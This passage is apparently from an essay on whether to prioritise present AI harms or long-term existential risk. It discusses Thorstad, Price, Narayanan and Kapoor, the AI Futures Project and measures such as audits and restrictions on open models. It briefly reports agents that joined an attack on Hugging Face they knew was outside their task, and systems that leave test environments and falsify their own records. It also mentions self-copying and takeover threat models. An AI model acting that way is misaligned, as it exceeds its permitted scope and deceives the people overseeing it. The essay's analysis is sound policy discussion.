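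Thorstad is less convincing when he relies on models' answers. He asked GPT-4o, now long out of date, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave the right reasons. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents identified attacking Hugging Face as outside their task but joined in anyway, so a system can give the right answer without acting on it. But those agents were trying to do well in a test. Thorstad's main point is the gap between breaking into a company and disempowering humanity, and that gap is still very large.

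If he is right, long-term work is worth less than its supporters think and should get fewer of the 100 units. It should get none only if the other arguments for the danger also fail, or if nobody can do anything useful about the danger.

### How low a probability still deserves attention

Huw Price, a philosopher who used to run a Cambridge centre on the future of AI, thinks people need a slogan for the rule that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities, and suggests the title of his essay, *Big bang, low bar*. Institutions already follow this rule in familiar cases. Emergency rooms, for example, treat many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who did would be much worse.

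Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger* as a cautionary tale. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned for months that the rubber seals might fail, and the evening before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two were lost, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

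For AI, Price repeats the threshold that he and Connelly had suggested for when a risk is worth looking into, which is commercial aviation's rate of one serious accident in about ten million flights. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, enough to be worth looking into. But aviation's rate is per flight, and nobody knows what corresponds to a flight for AI. It might be a new model or a year, and by Price's own estimate aviation as a whole has about three serious accidents a year. Price calls the 1 in 10 million figure very crude, and it is best to treat it as a reminder that the threshold is low.

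The usual objection is *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger threatens an unimaginable disaster unless the victim hands over his wallet, and if the victim doubts him, he names a bigger disaster. Someone who lets the size of a disaster make up for any improbability will always have to pay. Price accepts that this would be a problem for tiny probabilities, but says the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those probabilities ungrounded, so his reply won't satisfy anyone who shares their doubts.

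Investigating a long-term danger from AI doesn't require an estimate of its probability. Even a low probability is enough to justify investigation, and critics who believe nobody can estimate the probability can't be confident that it falls below that threshold. Deciding whether to restrict a technology is different because restrictions have drawbacks, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some would make catastrophes more likely. Even a low probability of that effect would justify investigating it too.

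### The case for starting early

Funders can move money from one problem to another in a week, but they can't develop a safeguard that quickly. Suppose a safeguard takes ten years to develop, and the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50. If work starts now, there is an 80 per cent chance that the safeguard will be ready first. If work starts in ten years, the chance falls to 60 per cent. This argument for starting early assumes only that preparation is slow and the date is uncertain, so it applies even if the danger isn't thought to be close.

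Starting early can also achieve more with the same total effort. If the square-root rule applies to each year separately, because only so many trained people are available in any year, then 2 units a year for ten years achieve about three times as much as 20 units in a single year. Problems that need a large minimum effort are an exception. In the first example, where A is worth twice as much as B, if work on B achieves nothing below 30 units, the 20 units that were best before are wasted and the best split is 70:30. If the minimum is above 64 units, the government should put nothing into B.

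Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare waiting with buying a fire extinguisher once the house is on fire. They quote a good objection from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who said in 2015 that designing protections against such a vague threat was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They reply that AI is already in use, so people can work on its safety while developing it. Littman's comparison is weaker now than it was in 2015, because researchers can study real systems that leave their test environments and falsify their own records.

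Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about a later period. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity. The AI Futures Project agrees that preparation is worth less the further away a danger is, but argues that it still has some value even 50 years ahead. It lists problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled, including antibiotic resistance, the shortage of nuclear power and unaffordable housing. These examples were chosen with hindsight, and they leave out dangers that never came, for which earlier generations were right not to prepare.

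The better argument for acting early on long-term risks is that some failures are permanent. A country that handles fraud badly this year fails its victims but can do better next year, whereas no one could correct a mistake that led to extinction. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh point out, in a passage Price quotes, that smaller decisions can also be hard to undo, because early choices about a technology can narrow later ones. This applies to present harms too, since a rule about hiring software or children's chatbots is easier to introduce before companies have built their businesses around not having one.

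### Measures that serve both concerns

Some measures help with both near-term misuse and long-term risk, so people can support them without ranking the two concerns. Other measures help with one and may make the other worse.

| Measure | Effect on misuse and mistakes | Effect on misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals which products cause harm, and how | Gives early warning of systems that act without authorisation |
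| Independent audits and whistleblower protection | Expose weak safeguards | Expose dangerous or secret development |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Keeps criminals from using a model without safeguards | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Better security for hospitals, power grids and software | Makes attacks harder | Does the same, up to some level of AI ability |
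| Releasing powerful models openly | Helps defenders and limits companies' power, but also helps attackers | Makes it impossible to recall a dangerous system |
| Limiting access to powerful models | Slows attackers, but may leave defenders without good tools | Leaves fewer systems to watch |

People who disagree sharply about the future have publicly agreed on much of the upper part of this table. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, with three members of the AI Futures Project, who had set out their forecast in *AI 2027*. The essay grew partly out of a two-day workshop where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

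Both groups want independent auditors, stronger protection for whistleblowers, public reports on why developers consider their systems safe, and more technical expertise in government. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, that today's systems should not control anything critical by themselves, and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. The AI Futures Project had earlier described Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75 per cent allies and 25 per cent opponents.

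In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan report no concrete federal action even on the measures that have agreement, which are transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame a government in which too many people can block a policy and too many procedures slow it down. The dispute over which concern comes first therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in Congress, though California showed that a legislature can act when it passed a law on incident reports and whistleblowers in 2025.

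How capable AI becomes will determine how long a measure continues to serve both concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, because a marketer's request for a persuasive email looks the same as a fraudster's. Spam filters and secure browsers work regardless of who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to protect people from misaligned AI.

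The AI Futures Project replies with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad and everyone else. A good password stops everyone else, but nothing stops Mossad. Intelligence agencies therefore don't rely on computer security alone. They also try to make sure their own agents are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment. The record so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor, since Hugging Face's ordinary defences caught OpenAI's agents, though late. But that record can't show what would happen with a far more capable attacker, which is the case the joke is about.

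### Restricting powerful models

The main conflict is in the last two rows of the table. If superintelligence is the danger, it makes sense to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations that governments can monitor. Narayanan and Kapoor call this *nonproliferation*, after the nuclear weapons policy. If the danger is people using AI for their own ends, they prefer *resilience*, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Resilience often means making AI more widely available, so that defenders have good tools and no company has too much power. They conclude that a defence against one danger can make the other worse, and that compromise is unlikely to work.

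They reject nonproliferation for several reasons. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so restrictions would have to become harsher every year to have the same effect. If most products relied on a few models, a fault in one would affect them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers outside the leading companies would be able to study the models. A model trained to refuse to look for security holes also couldn't help people find the holes they want to fix.

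Measures against misuse can also increase the danger from misalignment. A model with access to its users' search histories and other private data could better judge their intentions, but it would also have more information about people and more authority over them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such measures move AI closer to the powerful, independent systems that people fear.

The AI Futures Project calls the supposed trade-off a strawman. It favors rules for companies and treaties between countries, which it says would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. It doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and it expects companies' own models to become dangerous long before open ones do. It also doubts that wide access makes a society quicker to respond, just as a government that wants to cut off a terrorist group's money would rather deal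 with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

The examples of the banks and the worms are compatible, because concentration makes it easier for a government to act but also increases the damage if the few systems everyone depends on fail. The AI Futures Project is right that rules for the largest companies need not conflict with resilience. But it has only postponed the conflict over open models, because someone will have to decide whether to restrict them if they do become dangerous a few months after the companies' models.

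Kapoor and Narayanan moved some way towards the other side in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), a reply to Thompson (2026). By their account, Thompson accepts their view of the economy but thinks AI's risks justify extraordinary government action. They call action extraordinary to the extent that it responds to harms that haven't happened, burdens people who didn't cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They warn that such action tends to grow, and recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption, which later made online banking possible. But they grant that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

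This suggests a compromise that they thought unlikely in their first essay. Developers could give a powerful model to the people who protect hospitals and power grids before releasing it to everyone, which would use the defenders' head start that Pilz and colleagues describe. A restriction of a few months does little good by itself, but it could do a lot if defenders spend that time repairing their systems. The compromise would fail for a capability that nobody can defend against. An open release can't be undone, so the argument for restricting such a model is much stronger.

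Views about how unusual AI is don't fully determine which policies to support. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for nearly the opposite reason, that AI is so abnormal that the West can't risk slowing its own defences. Opposing control over models also doesn't require opposing all regulation. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

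### Proposals to join the two camps

Researchers have been trying to reconcile the two concerns for at least ten years. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) proposed that AI researchers should care more about benefiting society and less about capability for its own sake, that they should do more technical work on safety, and that governments should write AI policies and build closer links with AI developers. His example of the technical work is preventing harmful side effects when a machine pursues its goal, such as a drone that targets terrorists killing civilians, or a superintelligence that trades shares attacking people.

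The harms from the drone and the superintelligence are both side effects, but a solution for the drone might not work on the superintelligence, which could find ways round it. Baum's proposal about government is the safest of the three, since officials in touch with AI developers can write better rules whichever danger arrives. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued more generally that it is a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Price argues that, because budgets are limited, a joined-up approach reduces the risk of inefficient specialisation, and he credits Sætra and Danaher with similar points. This is sensible for an institute or a government, but less clearly so for an individual researcher, who usually needs to specialise to achieve anything.

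Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow the legal idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people support the same decision for different reasons without settling which reasons are right. The two camps could then cooperate on chosen policies without either converting the other. The joint essay in Asterisk is a good example of this working, at least in theory. The approach can't help with open models, because there the camps disagree about the decision itself. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, want the two camps to work on shared goals: that people keep meaningful control of their lives alongside AI, and that rival powers remain stable. A funder would still have to choose between projects that serve those goals.

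A bolder way to reconcile the two camps is to argue that present AI already affects the chance of extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, take the term *risk factor* from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not destroy humanity's prospects by itself, but it makes a catastrophe more likely or a good response harder. War between great powers is the standard example. AI need not be as capable as a person to act as a risk factor. Present systems could encourage an arms race between the United States and China, help governments watch their citizens, or fill public debate with falsehoods.

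Their paper offers causal pathways as a hypothesis and doesn't estimate how much risk each adds. An invented example shows why the amount matters. Suppose AI-made disinformation raises the yearly chance of a nuclear war from 1 to 1.1 per cent, and one such war in a hundred would end in extinction. Disinformation then adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of extinction. That is 100 times Price's bar, if that bar is yearly, and about a thousandth of the risk implied by Hubinger's estimate for AI. Someone who accepts his estimate has a reason to welcome work on disinformation but not to put it first. Almost anything that makes the world less stable is a risk factor to some degree, so calling something a risk factor doesn't show how much to spend on it.

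Atoosa Kasirzadeh, also a philosopher, goes further in a distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor quote. She separates *decisive* existential risk, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence taking over, from *accumulative* risk, "a gradual accumulation of critical AI-induced threats" that weakens societies and their institutions. If she is right, today's harms could be the early part of a catastrophe, and it makes little sense to ask whether to deal with them before or after the existential risk.

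Narayanan and Kapoor say that their own priorities roughly match the accumulative kind of risk, but they doubt that such harms would end in extinction or permanent ruin. They worry less about attackers than Kasirzadeh does and more about companies and governments using AI to pursue their own interests. Their doubt seems reasonable, because societies also repair damage. To show that the harms accumulate, researchers would need evidence that AI is wearing down trust, elections or security faster than people can restore them. Such evidence would be a strong reason to spend more on present harms, even for people who care only about extinction.
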